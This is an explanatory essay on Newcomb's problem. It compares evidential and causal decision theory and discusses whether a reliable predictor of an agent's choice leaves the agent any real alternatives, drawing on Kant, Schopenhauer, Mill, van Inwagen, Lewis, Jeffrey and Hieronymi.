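# Predicting an agent's choice better than the agent can: what "could have chosen otherwise" means in decision theory

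## Newcomb's problem and the two standard ways to compare options

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. The textbook method starts with a list of options, the acts that the agent treats as ones it can choose. For each option, the agent considers the states the world might be in, judges how good the outcome would be in each, and averages those values, weighted by the probability of each state. That average is the option's expected utility, and the agent should take the option with the highest expected utility.

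This is enough for most decisions, but problems arise when the situation includes a predictor, meaning someone or something that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast. The agent's choice is then evidence about what the predictor has already done, and it becomes unclear which probabilities should go into the average and in what sense the agent has more than one option to compare.

### The two boxes

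The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick introduced to other philosophers in a 1969 essay. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that Nozick returned to the puzzle in 1974 and 1993.

An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast the agent's choice. It put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing.

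| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The agent knows all of this, including the predictor's rule and its high reliability. It does not know which forecast the predictor made, so it does not know what the opaque box contains, but it knows that the contents will not change. *Newcomb's Problem*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, puts the predictor's accuracy at 99% and has the boxes sealed before the agent enters the room.

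In either column of the table, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. An option that does better in every state "dominates" its rival, and it seems odd to turn down a dominant option. But almost everyone who one-boxes leaves with $1,000,000, while almost everyone who two-boxes leaves with $1,000. Philosophers disagree about which to choose. In a 2020 survey of the profession, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

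### Evidential decision theory

Dominance reasoning is not always safe, which is one reason to look for a more general rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if she will pass and also if she will fail, so she should not study. She wrongly assumes that her chance of passing is the same either way, when studying makes passing more likely. A more general rule has to let the probability of each state depend in some way on the option under consideration.

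Evidential decision theory (EDT), which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965, handles this with ordinary conditional probabilities. Write P(S | A) for the probability of state S given that the agent does A, and U(A and S) for the value of doing A when S obtains. Then the value of an option A is

V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × U(A and S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × U(A and S₂) + … ,

with one term for each possible state. In words, the agent supposes that it has just learned that it does A, updates its beliefs on that news, and asks how good things look. It then picks the option that would be the best news.

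Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and treat dollars as the measure of value. If the agent one-boxes, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw it and filled the opaque box:

V(one-boxing) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

If the agent two-boxes, there is a 99% chance that the opaque box is empty and a 1% chance that the predictor slipped up:

V(two-boxing) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

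So EDT favours one-boxing by a huge margin. The margin might suggest that the result needs a nearly perfect predictor, but it doesn't. Let p be the predictor's accuracy. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000. Setting the two equal gives

p = 1,001,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.5005.

| Accuracy of the predictor | EDT value of one-boxing | EDT value of two-boxing |
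|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The threshold is this low because the guaranteed $1,000 is tiny next to the possible $1 million. If the transparent box held $500,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

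The calculation above needs the predictor to be right about 99% of the one-boxers and 99% of the two-boxers, not just 99% of people overall. Suppose 99% of people take both boxes and a predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone. This predictor is right 99% of the time, but the rare one-boxer also finds an empty box, so EDT recommends two-boxing. More generally, with these pay-offs, EDT favours one-boxing whenever the probability of finding the million is more than a tenth of a percentage point higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing, so the predictor has to track differences between agents but need not track them well.

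### Causal decision theory

Conditional probabilities measure evidence, and something can be evidence for a state without causing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, the next toss is more likely to land heads too, but the first toss did not influence the second. Two-boxers think EDT confuses evidence with causation. The philosopher David Lewis accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news", in which the agent acts to get good news about matters it cannot control.

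The alternative is causal decision theory (CDT), on which the agent should choose the act it expects to bring about the best outcome, holding fixed what the act cannot affect. An early formula for it comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, which he wrote in May 1972 after coming across Nozick's puzzle. Stalnaker replaced the conditional probability P(S | A) with the probability of a conditional statement, "if I were to do A, then S would be the case", written A > S:

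U(A) = P(A > S₁) × U(A and S₁) + P(A > S₂) × U(A and S₂) + … .

He reasoned that an agent deliberates by comparing what will happen if it does one thing with what would happen if it did another. Since the agent will take only one of its options, the conditional statements about the others turn out to be counterfactuals, which describe what would be the case if something untrue were true. While the agent is still deciding, it usually can't tell which of the statements will turn out to be counterfactual.

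In Newcomb's problem the act does not influence the forecast. On Stalnaker's approach the probability that the million would be there if the agent one-boxed is therefore just the probability that it is there, and the same goes for two-boxing. Call this probability q. Then

U(one-boxing) = q × $1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Two-boxing is ahead by exactly $1,000 whatever q is, so an agent should take both boxes whether it is almost certain that the opaque box is full or almost certain that it is empty. The predictor's accuracy does not affect this comparison.

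The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that Stalnaker's formula still favours two-boxing when the columns of the table are relabelled "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". With these labels, two-boxing no longer dominates, and an agent who assigned 99% to "the predictor is right" under both options would get EDT's figures again. But the act affects whether the predictor is right. If the forecast was one-boxing, one-boxing would make it correct and two-boxing would make it incorrect. When comparing the options, EDT keeps the predictor's reliability constant, while CDT keeps the contents of the box constant.

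The statistician Arvid Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains the same difference more mechanically. He describes a situation as a set of equations, each computing one variable from its causes. His running example is an imagined genetic lesion that makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. To find out how smokers fare, which is the evidential question, one averages over the people who in fact smoke, a disproportionate number of whom have the lesion. To find out what smoking would do, one deletes the equation that determines whether a person smokes, sets "smokes" by hand, and recomputes everything that depends on it. The lesion stays as it was because smoking does not cause it.

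The same procedure applies to Newcomb's problem. The forecast depends on what the agent was like beforehand, so setting the act by hand does not change it. But doing so removes the equation that links the agent's character to the agent's choice, and the predictor relied on that link to make the forecast.

Stalnaker rejected the evidential alternative, saying that if an act is merely a sign of something good, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for doing it. He accepted that an agent who has just taken both boxes should bet that it will not get the million, and that an agent who has just taken one should bet that it will. In his view, this gives the two-boxer no reason to wish it had chosen differently, because a different choice would have changed the betting odds but not whether the million was in the box.

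One-boxers answer that their policy makes people rich. Defenders of CDT usually reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case in which the predictor rewards irrationality, and that each one-boxer would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Some, such as Howard Sobel, say the same even about a predictor who is certain to be right. That reply depends on holding the prediction fixed while supposing a different act, which critics dispute. *Two-boxing is irrational*, for example, points out that ordinary English "if" statements often let the past vary to fit the supposition. Functional decision theory (FDT), a newer rival to both theories, supports one-boxing on different grounds. Under FDT, the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside the predictor.

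### Three senses of "could have chosen otherwise"

Both formulas assign a value to the option the agent does not take, so both treat it as an option the agent could have taken. Whether that is true depends on what "could" means, and discussions of predictors use the word in at least three senses.

**Physical possibility given the past.** In this sense, an agent could have one-boxed if it one-boxes in some continuation of the actual past that obeys the actual laws of nature. If the world is deterministic, the past and the laws allow only one continuation, so nobody could ever have done otherwise. A reliable predictor does not show that the world is deterministic, since someone who understands people's habits well might forecast choices with 99% accuracy even in a world with plenty of chance. But determinism causes problems for comparing options even without a predictor. Arif Ahmed has argued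 that CDT goes wrong in some deterministic cases, and Kment, among others, has responded with a new account, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*.

In the **ability** sense, an agent could have one-boxed if it had the skill, opportunity and bodily control that one-boxing takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a demanding version, on which the principle of maximizing utility applies only when the agent can adopt any of its options immediately and at will. Ability differs from physical possibility. Someone who doesn't know a safe's combination can't open it at will, even though no law of nature prevents her from dialing the right numbers by chance.

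Many philosophers think an agent can keep its abilities even in a world where physics allows only one outcome. Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, imagines walking across a plain and meeting a perfect mirror-image double who makes every move he makes. He concludes that the universe must be both symmetrical and fully deterministic. This doesn't bother him, because he has never thought that determinism conflicts with freedom, and he still regards himself as making decisions. Those who think freedom requires an undetermined future will disagree, and Newcomb's problem doesn't settle the disagreement.

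**Openness to the agent's knowledge.** In this sense, an agent could one-box if nothing it knows rules out that it will. This can differ from what the agent is able to do. A man deciding whether to leave a room may not know that the door has locked. For all he knows, he will walk out, although he is unable to. Conversely, a woman with a cigarette and a lighter may be able to light up but know from long experience that she won't.

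Openness in this third sense is always relative to someone. The agent in front of the boxes has not yet decided and has not heard the forecast, so both options may be open as far as it knows. At the same moment, the predictor may be able to rule one out because it has studied the agent.

Just above the 50.05% threshold, EDT and CDT already disagree about what to do, although a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss gives no one a reason to think that an option is unavailable in any of the three senses. So their disagreement does not come from the loss of alternatives. The worry that alternatives are lost grows as the predictor improves, and it affects both theories.

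### Why the comparison needs alternatives

EDT uses the conditional probability P(S | A), which the standard definition gives as the probability of A and S together divided by the probability of A. If the agent becomes certain that it will not do A, the probability of A is zero and the division is undefined. On this definition, A then has no defined value, so EDT cannot compare it with the other options.

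CDT avoids this difficulty because it does not divide by the probability of the act, but it relies on statements about what would happen if the agent did A. On Stalnaker's account, "if the agent did A, X would happen" is true when X happens in the nearest possible world where the agent does A, and it is automatically true if there is no such world. If one-boxing were impossible in the relevant sense, "if I one-boxed, I would get a million dollars" and "if I one-boxed, I would get nothing" would both be true, and neither would help the agent decide.

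To choose by comparing options, an agent needs at least two that it can coherently suppose itself taking. Suppose an arbitrarily accurate predictor has studied the agent's character, concluded that the agent will take both boxes, and left the opaque box empty. The agent is still deliberating about what it would get by one-boxing. If the prediction is bound to be right, it is hard to see in what sense one-boxing is an option that the agent can compare with two-boxing.

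## The argument that prediction from character leaves no alternative

A predictor of this kind works from the agent's character constants, the stable traits, preferences and habits of decision that, together with the circumstances, allow someone to forecast a choice. If the forecast is good enough, it can look as though the agent never had a choice at all. In steps, the reasoning goes:

1. The agent's character and circumstances fix what it will do.
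2. Both exist before the choice, and someone else can know them.
3. So someone else can know beforehand what the agent will do.
4. What someone knows beforehand cannot fail to happen.
5. So no alternative was open to the agent, and its feeling that one was open is an illusion.

These steps are much older than Newcomb's problem, and the philosophers who accepted the early ones did not all accept the last.

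### Kant, Schopenhauer and Mill

Kant, in *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), wrote that an observer who knew all of a person's motives, and every outside event that could influence them, could calculate the person's conduct "with as great certainty as a lunar or solar eclipse". He thought the person would still be free, though he didn't claim that humans have this much insight into each other.

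Kant gives the example of a thief whose theft, as an event in time, follows from earlier causes that are out of his power by the time he acts. Kant thought this would destroy freedom if events in time were all there is. He therefore held that a person also exists outside time, as a "thing in itself", and that the character we observe over a lifetime is only how that person appears to us. On this view, the timeless self is responsible for the character, so the thief could have refrained from stealing even though the theft, as an event in time, was bound to happen.

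Kant rejected the easier answer that an act is free as long as its causes lie inside the agent. A clock moves its own hands, and a turnspit (a device for roasting meat) keeps turning by itself once wound, but neither has the kind of freedom that makes a person responsible. For Kant it made no difference whether the inner causes were springs or thoughts, because both trace back to a past that the agent can no longer affect.

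His own answer, which he admitted was hard to explain clearly, makes the large assumption that the self exists outside time. This gives a decision theorist little to work with. An agent in front of two boxes has to compare two acts at a particular moment, and it is not obvious that a self outside time has two acts to compare then.

Arthur Schopenhauer was harsher about individual acts. His *Essay on the Freedom of the Will*, which won a prize from the Norwegian Scientific Society in 1839, held that everyone has an inborn character that never changes, and that acts follow from character and motive as strictly as physical effects follow from their causes. His best-known illustration, reproduced in English in Goodreads' *Essay on the Freedom of the Will Quotes*, is a man in the street at six in the evening who tells himself that he could go for a walk, climb the tower to see the sunset, go to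 the theater, or run out of the city gate and never come back. The man thinks that all of this is up to him, and that he is just as free in going home to his wife instead. Schopenhauer compares him to water that tells itself it could make high waves or rush downhill but is choosing to stay in its pond, when it can do those things only in a storm or on a slope.

The comparison shows what the man gets wrong. "I could go to the theater" has an unstated condition, something like "if I wanted to more than I want to go home", and he overlooks the fact that the condition does not hold this evening. But unlike the water's list, the man's list of options might affect where he goes. If thinking about his friends reminds him that one of them is ill, he may end up at that friend's house. So even if Schopenhauer is right that the man will do only one thing, given what he is like and what he thinks of,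 it doesn't follow that going through the options makes no difference. Schopenhauer didn't abandon freedom entirely either. Like Kant, he located it in what a person is rather than in the chain of events.

John Stuart Mill accepted in *A System of Logic* (1843) that if we knew a person thoroughly, and knew all the inducements acting on them, we could foretell their conduct as surely as any physical event. He saw nothing depressing in this. He observed that our close friends are often sure of what we will do, and we don't feel less free because of it. We may even be offended if they have doubts.

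Mill blamed the worry on the word "necessity". Following David Hume, he thought causation was nothing more than the same effects reliably following the same causes, but "necessity" also suggests that the effect will come whatever anyone does. Death by starvation is necessary in this sense for someone who can't get food, but death by poison is not, since an antidote or a stomach pump will sometimes prevent it. Mill thought human acts were like the poisoning case, because except in some cases of mania no motive is so strong that others can't counteract it. Someone who forgets this becomes a fatalist, who believes that the act will happen however hard anyone struggles against it. Prediction doesn't support that belief. If a patient is predicted to recover because she will take the antidote, the prediction gives her no reason not to take it.

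Kant thought that past causes take an act out of the agent's power, while Mill thought they only make it certain what the agent will do with that power. Mill's answer depends partly on Hume's account of causation, so it will be less convincing to a reader who thinks laws of nature do more than summarize regularities. But his point about the antidote doesn't depend on Hume, and it is enough to refute fatalism.

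### Whether character fixes the act

Mill defended the first premise by saying that it merely puts everyone's experience into words. He said we hesitate to predict someone because we aren't sure that we know the person or the situation well enough. But we experience only moderate success at predicting people we know, and even a highly reliable predictor would not show that character fixes every act.

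The premise allows a person's character to change, though Schopenhauer believed that it stays the same for life. Mill held that people can partly remake their own characters by putting themselves under influences that will change them. The social reformer Robert Owen taught that circumstances form people's characters, and Mill considered his followers' objection that a person changes only if she wants to, and that she didn't give herself that want. Mill agreed that the want comes from somewhere else, usually from painful experience of her earlier character. He denied that this leaves her powerless, since someone who wants to change often can, and someone who doesn't want to has no reason to be discouraged.

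In Newcomb's problem, the effect of changing one's character depends mostly on when the change happens. A person who works on becoming a one-boxer before the predictor studies her may change the forecast. If she changes her mind afterwards, the box still holds whatever the predictor put in it, and a good predictor may have foreseen the change.

The second premise has a timing problem of its own. "Circumstances" could include everything up to the moment of choice, such as a stray thought that occurs to the agent as it reaches for a box. Some of these circumstances don't exist yet when the predictor makes its forecast, so it has to infer them from an earlier state of the world. In a deterministic world that earlier state is enough in principle, but otherwise the forecast could turn out wrong.

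The predictor still doesn't need to know everything. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, argue that if the predictor's success is no accident, signs of the final choice must already exist when it makes its forecast, even if the agent doesn't know about them and changes its mind several times before choosing. They compare this to political opinions, which come in clusters. Someone who knows that a person is on the left can probably guess her view of gun registration without examining her brain. The comparison makes reliable forecasting plausible, but it doesn't show that the agent has no alternative, since holding left-wing views doesn't make it impossible to oppose gun registration.

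### From "it will happen" to "it must happen"

Suppose that the predictor really does know that the agent will take both boxes. The fourth premise says that the agent then can't fail to take both. It sounds like a truism because nobody can know something false. But that fact about knowledge supports only the first of these two statements:

- Necessarily, if the predictor knows that the agent will two-box, the agent will two-box.
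- If the predictor knows that the agent will two-box, then necessarily the agent will two-box.

The first statement means that it can't both be true that the predictor knows the agent will two-box and that the agent one-boxes. The second means that the act itself is necessary. Philosophers call inferring the second from the first a scope fallacy, because it changes how much of the sentence the word "necessarily" applies to. For example, it is necessarily true that if Tom is a bachelor, he is unmarried, but this doesn't mean that he is unable to marry. If he married, he would stop being a bachelor.

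Even an infallible predictor leaves two of the four combinations in Newcomb's problem:

| | Agent takes only the opaque box | Agent takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor believed the agent would one-box | Possible | Impossible |
| Predictor believed the agent would two-box | Impossible | Possible |

If the agent takes both boxes, the bottom right cell is the actual one. The table does not rule out the top left cell, in which the agent one-boxes and the predictor has believed all along that it would.

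The fallacious step also proves too much, since it would make every truth about the future unavoidable, including truths about coin tosses that nobody had predicted. Necessarily, if it is true that the agent will two-box, then it will two-box. Moving "necessarily" onto the act gives the conclusion that the agent will necessarily two-box, and the same move could be made with any truth about the future.

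A defender can repair the argument, and avoid the scope fallacy, by adding that no one can now control the past. The predictor knew yesterday what the agent would do today. The agent can't change that fact, and the predictor's knowledge guarantees the act, so the agent can't change the act either. Theologians have long debated the same reasoning with God as the predictor. Mill noted that religious defenders of free will had always considered it compatible with God's foreknowledge, and said that if so, it is compatible with anyone else's too.

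For an ordinary predictor, "the predictor knew" is partly a fact about today, although the repaired argument treats it as purely a fact about yesterday. By yesterday evening the predictor had its evidence, had formed a belief and had filled the box or left it empty, but whether that belief counted as knowledge depended partly on what the agent would do today. The facts that were complete yesterday guarantee the act only if the predictor could not have been wrong, or if the past and the laws of nature allow only one act. For a predictor who studies character, the argument therefore has to rely on determinism, which makes the predictor unnecessary to the argument.

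### The consequence argument

Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known argument of this kind in 1975. Philosophers call it the consequence argument, because it starts from the idea that in a deterministic world our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and the distant past. Let P be a complete description of the world at some time before anyone was born, let L be the laws of nature, and take an agent who has just two-boxed. Adapted to this case, the argument runs:

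1. If determinism is true, P and L together entail that the agent two-boxes.
2. If the agent could have one-boxed, it could have made it false that it two-boxes.
3. If it could have made that false, it could have made "P and L" false, since "P and L" entails it.
4. If it could have made "P and L" false, it could have made L false, since nobody can do anything about P.
5. Nobody can make a law of nature false.
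6. So if determinism is true, the agent could not have one-boxed.

Van Inwagen also gave a version that relies on a single rule, which he called Beta. Np means "p is true, and nobody has ever had any choice about it". Beta lets us infer Nq from Np and N(if p, then q). For example, if nobody has a choice about an asteroid hitting the Earth in 2100, or about life ending if it does, then nobody has a choice about life ending. If p describes the distant past and the laws, and q describes the agent's act, the conclusion is that nobody had a choice about the act.

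In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a flaw in Beta. It's a truth of logic that if p, then if q, then both p and q, and nobody has a choice about truths of logic. So two uses of Beta take us from Np and Nq to N(p and q). But this inference fails for a fair coin that nobody tossed. Nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, since nobody can make a fair coin land heads, and the same is true of tails. Yet somebody did have a choice about its landing neither heads nor tails, because they could have tossed it.

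Defenders of the argument reply by making N stricter, so that it covers a truth only if nothing anyone could do might make it false. A toss might have come up heads, so N no longer applies to "the coin does not land heads", and the counterexample fails. Van Inwagen later rephrased N as "humanly unalterable". Under either wording, the distant past and the laws still look unalterable, so the coin example refutes the original rule but does little to weaken the idea behind it.

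### Compatibilist replies

Compatibilists think that people in a deterministic world can be free and able to do otherwise. Their oldest reply is a conditional analysis of "could", on which "the agent could have one-boxed" means "the agent would have one-boxed if it had chosen to". This can be true even if determinism is, because the conditional describes a case in which something earlier was different. Mill similarly wrote that we feel we could resist a motive if we wished to prove that we could, and that the wish would then be a new cause. G. E. Moore defended a similar analysis in 1912.

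The usual objection is that the agent may be unable to meet the condition. Someone with a severe phobia of spiders would pick one up if she chose to, since nothing is wrong with her hands, but she can't bring herself to choose it. The conditional is true even though she can't pick up the spider. A critic can say that a two-boxer's character works the same way, since he can't bring himself to leave the $1,000 behind.

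A compatibilist can answer by asking what it would take for each agent to choose differently. Suppose that one two-boxer would take only the opaque box if the transparent one held a $10 fine, or if someone showed him a mistake in his reasoning. A second feels compelled to grab any transparent box he sees, whatever it holds and whatever anyone tells him. Only the second resembles the phobic, yet a predictor might forecast both with the same accuracy, so the difference between them isn't how predictable they are. The incompatibilist will say that the first man still could not have one-boxed with the pay-offs and beliefs he actually had. That's true if "could" means that the actual past and laws allow it, but the compatibilist never claimed that he could have one-boxed in that sense.

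David Lewis replied to van Inwagen more directly in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981). If a deterministic agent had one-boxed, something about the past or the laws would have been different. Lewis thought the distant past would have been the same, and that a small event contrary to our actual laws would have happened shortly before the act, just enough to lead the agent to one-box. This seems to give the agent a miraculous power, but Lewis distinguished two claims:

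- The agent is able to do something that would itself break a law, or would cause an event that breaks one.
- The agent is able to do something such that, if it did it, a law would have been broken at some point.

Lewis denied the first claim and accepted the second. Taking one box is an ordinary arm movement that breaks no law, and it doesn't cause the small miracle, which has already happened. If "make L false" in the consequence argument is meant in the first claim's sense, step 5 is true but step 4 is false, because an agent could have done something that "P and L" rules out without that act breaking any law. If it is meant in the second claim's sense, step 4 is true but step 5 is false. The argument works only if one meaning makes both steps true, and Lewis saw no such meaning.

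Incompatibilists find the second ability hard to believe in because nobody could exercise it unless a miracle happened first. Lewis's reply shows that the consequence argument doesn't refute compatibilism from premises a compatibilist has to accept, but it won't persuade someone who thinks an ability requires a lawful route from the actual past. (The choice between a different past and a broken law also affects how an agent should bet on the past, which is a separate problem for causal decision theory.) Both sides can accept that determinism rules out the alternative as a physical possibility, but they disagree about whether the agent also loses the ability.

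### A predictor who is right nine times out of ten

Suppose that character predicts only 90% of choices. The third step of the character argument then yields only a forecast that is probably right, so the fourth step, which is about knowledge, doesn't apply. The wife of Schopenhauer's man may be 90% sure that he'll come home, but it would be strange to conclude that he is 90% unable to go to the theater.

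A predictor can be right 90% of the time for different reasons, which have different implications for the agent's alternatives. The errors may come from gaps in what the predictor knows. The world could then still be deterministic, and the consequence argument applies just as before.

The misses may instead reflect real chance. If every choice has a one-in-ten chance of going against the agent's character, then both acts were physically possible. But this doesn't help the agent if the chance lies in an arm that sometimes twitches toward the wrong box, because the agent can't use that alternative. Libertarians, who think free will exists and requires an undetermined future, usually want the chance to lie in the agent's weighing of reasons, so that the agent would have had reasons for either choice.

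The figure may also be an average over different kinds of people. Suppose that 80 of 100 players are so set in their ways that the predictor always gets them right. It can only guess about the other 20, and gets 10 of them right. Its overall accuracy is 90%, although no individual player is 90% predictable. A player who knows only the overall figure can't tell which group she is in.

So the predictor's success rate is a poor guide to whether an agent has alternatives. There's no reason to think that an ability disappears as the rate rises from 90% to 99%, and even a perfect record could come from luck, or from free choices that all happened to match the predictions. Viger and colleagues say that the exact percentage doesn't matter for their analysis, as long as the predictor detects a real causal process.

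An agent can have freedom over an act even if the act meets a stricter test of predictability, namely that someone can predict it even when the agent is trying hard to be unpredictable. Suppose someone bets a woman $100,000 that he can say each evening which side of the bed she will get out of the next morning, and he is right more than three-quarters of the time for a month. She can't randomize well enough to beat him, but she could get out on the left on any morning she liked. The stricter test also doesn't fit the standard Newcomb problem, where the player wants the million dollars and has no particular wish to be unpredictable.

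Evidential and causal decision theory still differ on which act to choose even when the predictor is 90% accurate, a level at which the argument from foreknowledge fails.

### Whether Newcomb's problem is a decision at all

Within decision theory, the worry about character is narrower. Perhaps people usually make real choices, but someone facing Newcomb's predictor does not. If so, neither theory gives that person the wrong advice, because they have no choice to make.

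Richard Jeffrey, who founded evidential decision theory, came to this view late in life. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, reports that in 1983 Jeffrey called Newcomb's problem "a secular, sci-fi successor to the problems of predestination". In a book published in 2004, he no longer regarded it as a genuine decision problem, and he compared it to M. C. Escher's picture of a staircase that climbs continuously back to its starting point.

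In *Decision*, a chapter he put online, Jeffrey describes Newcomb problems as ones in which people see their acts as mere symptoms of conditions that they would promote or prevent if they could. He suggested that we can tell whether someone thinks one event promotes another by how their probabilities change as they make up their mind. In an ordinary decision, such as whether to carry an umbrella, I become more confident that I'll stay dry as I make up my mind to carry it, while the probability that I'll stay dry *given* that I carry it remains the same.

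Newcomb's problem doesn't work this way. Suppose that the predictor is 99% accurate and that the agent starts out thinking it equally likely to take one box or both. It then gives the million a 50% chance of being there. It deliberates and becomes 90% confident that it will one-box. If it still trusts the predictor to be right 99% of the time about each option, its confidence in the million should now be

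0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892.

So the agent has become much more confident about the contents of a sealed box just by making up its mind. If it instead keeps the probability of the million at 50%, on the grounds that its thinking can't affect the box, it has to give up the 99%, because the probability of the million given one-boxing can then be at most 0.5 / 0.9, or about 56%. The agent can treat its deliberation as one more symptom or as independent of the box, but independence is inconsistent with the predictor's stated accuracy. Jeffrey concluded, roughly, that agents with this much evidence about what their acts are correlated with can't see themselves as choosing freely.

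This conclusion is hard to defend because the same conflict arises with much weaker predictors. With 60% accuracy, the agent's confidence in the million rises from 50% to 58% as it becomes 90% sure of one-boxing. If that change shows that the agent isn't deciding, then nobody makes a decision when a friend who can guess their choices 60% of the time has acted on a guess. If only larger changes count, Jeffrey's defenders need to explain how large a change must be and why.

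In 1977, J. L. Mackie raised a related doubt about whether a player has an open choice when someone can reliably predict what the player will do. The doubt is reasonable for some predictors, such as a hypnotist who plants a choice in the player's mind and then "predicts" it. Asking what that player should do is pointless, because the player's reasons make no difference. A predictor that reads character doesn't interfere with the player's reasoning in this way, so the doubt needs further support in that case.

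Slezak thinks that the question of what to choose has no right answer, because the predictor mirrors the agent's own decision and so the agent is really playing against itself. He rejects the usual explanation of why the forecast matches the choice, which is that an earlier state of the agent's brain causes both. He argues that if the predictor reads an early state, the agent might still choose differently, and the predictor could be wrong. If the relevant state is the decision itself, it comes too late to have caused the forecast.

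A character-based predictor can accept the first half of this apparent dilemma. An early state can reliably lead to a later decision without being that decision, just as dark clouds can be a reliable sign of rain. The predictor will occasionally be wrong, which the standard problem allows. Slezak's argument has more force against a supernatural predictor whose success has no causal explanation, which is the kind he thinks the puzzle is really about.

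The best reply to the "not a decision" view is that deliberation is how character produces the act. When a predictor forecasts that a careful, greedy person will take both boxes, it expects her to notice the $1,000, reason that the contents are fixed, and act on that reasoning, so her deliberation is part of the forecast. Viger and colleagues say that the causal process the predictor can foresee is the same process that makes up the agent's reasoning, so they think predictability does not threaten a person's autonomy. They make an exception for some kinds of libertarianism, on which a free decision must be completely independent of everything that came before it. On those views, they say, the problem makes no sense without a supernatural predictor.

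Predicting a person's choice is like predicting what a calculator will show. Anyone who knows that 71 + 12 = 83 can predict what a working calculator will show, but the calculator still has to do the addition, and the prediction is right only because the addition comes out that way. A critic may object that we don't ask whether the calculator *should* show 83 or 84, so if people are like calculators, we shouldn't ask what they should choose either. But a person deciding between the boxes, unlike a calculator, often responds to arguments about what she should take, and a competent predictor has to allow for this.

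This reply shows that deliberating isn't pointless, even when others already know what someone will choose. It doesn't show that the option she rejects was physically possible, or what she would have found in the box if she had taken that option. It also assumes that she reaches her conclusion by deliberating. An agent that knew its own character as well as the predictor does might know the conclusion before it started deliberating.

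## Whether one can deliberate about a choice one already expects to make

Most people can guess some of their own choices in advance. A woman who has read about Newcomb's problem and knows that she hates passing up money may expect to take both boxes before she has thought the problem through. If she then thinks it through, it is unclear whether she is making a decision or just observing herself reach the conclusion she expected. The answer depends on what an agent has to leave open to deliberate.

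### What deliberation has to leave open

Peter van Inwagen, who gave the consequence argument, held in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) that anyone who deliberates between two acts shows a belief that each of them is within her power. He thought that not knowing what she will do is not enough, and he illustrated this with a man in a room with two doors. The man believes that one door is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but he has no idea which is which. He therefore doesn't know which door he will leave by, yet he can't deliberate about which to leave by and can only decide which to try first.

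If van Inwagen is right, a determinist, who thinks that the past and the laws of nature rule out every act but one, contradicts herself whenever she deliberates. He accepted this consequence. But determinists still compare holidays and job offers, and they don't seem to give up their determinism each time. That is some reason to look for a weaker condition on deliberation.

Tomis Kapitan (1986) and Derk Pereboom (2008) explain what deliberation requires in terms of what the agent knows or believes. On Pereboom's version, a rational deliberator can't be certain that she will do the act or that she won't, and she must see no conflict between the act and what she already treats as settled. She must also believe that her deliberation works, so that if she judged an act best, she would normally do it for that reason. This second condition explains why a man who knows that one of two doors is locked,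 but not which one, can't deliberate about which to leave by. He doesn't believe that he would leave by the left door if he judged it best, because it may be locked. A determinist can meet both conditions, since she can believe that her choice is already fixed without knowing what it is.

On this account, a predictor's knowledge of the agent is harmless, however good it is. What would end deliberation is the agent's own certainty.

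Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that even certainty about what one will do doesn't get in the way of deciding to do it. She distinguishes two questions that a tennis player might ask. Whether she *will* lose the match is a question about what is going to happen, which anybody could ask about her and which she answers with evidence, such as her opponent's form. Whether *to* lose the match is a question about what to do, which she answers with reasons to lose, such as saving her strength for the next round. She could conclude that she will lose by answering either question, but no amount of evidence on the first amounts to a decision on the second. A prediction therefore can't replace a decision, but Hieronymi denies that this makes it an obstacle to deciding.

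Her main example is a person deciding whether to adopt a child. A close friend is confident that she will. The person trusts her friend's judgement and becomes confident too, and she may even do a little planning on that basis. But the decision is complicated and momentous, and she has not made it. She doesn't yet see the reasons the way her friend expects her to. As she works through them and they begin to convince her, she doesn't need to forget what her friend said. If anything, she becomes surer that her friend knows her well.

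Because the forecast comes from a friend, the person in the example is certain of her choice before the reasons have convinced her. If she had instead predicted it by going through the reasons and finding them convincing, a critic could say that she had already decided and that her certainty came from the decision.

Hieronymi does keep one condition, which is that the outcome must depend on the decision. She calls an outcome "impervious" if no decision of the agent's will affect it, and she points out that this is different from being certain:

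| | Depends on the agent's decision | Does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is certain of it | Adopting the child, after hearing the friend | Dying one day |
| The agent is uncertain of it | Taking a job she is in two minds about | Whether a genetic condition with a 30% chance of turning fatal will do so |

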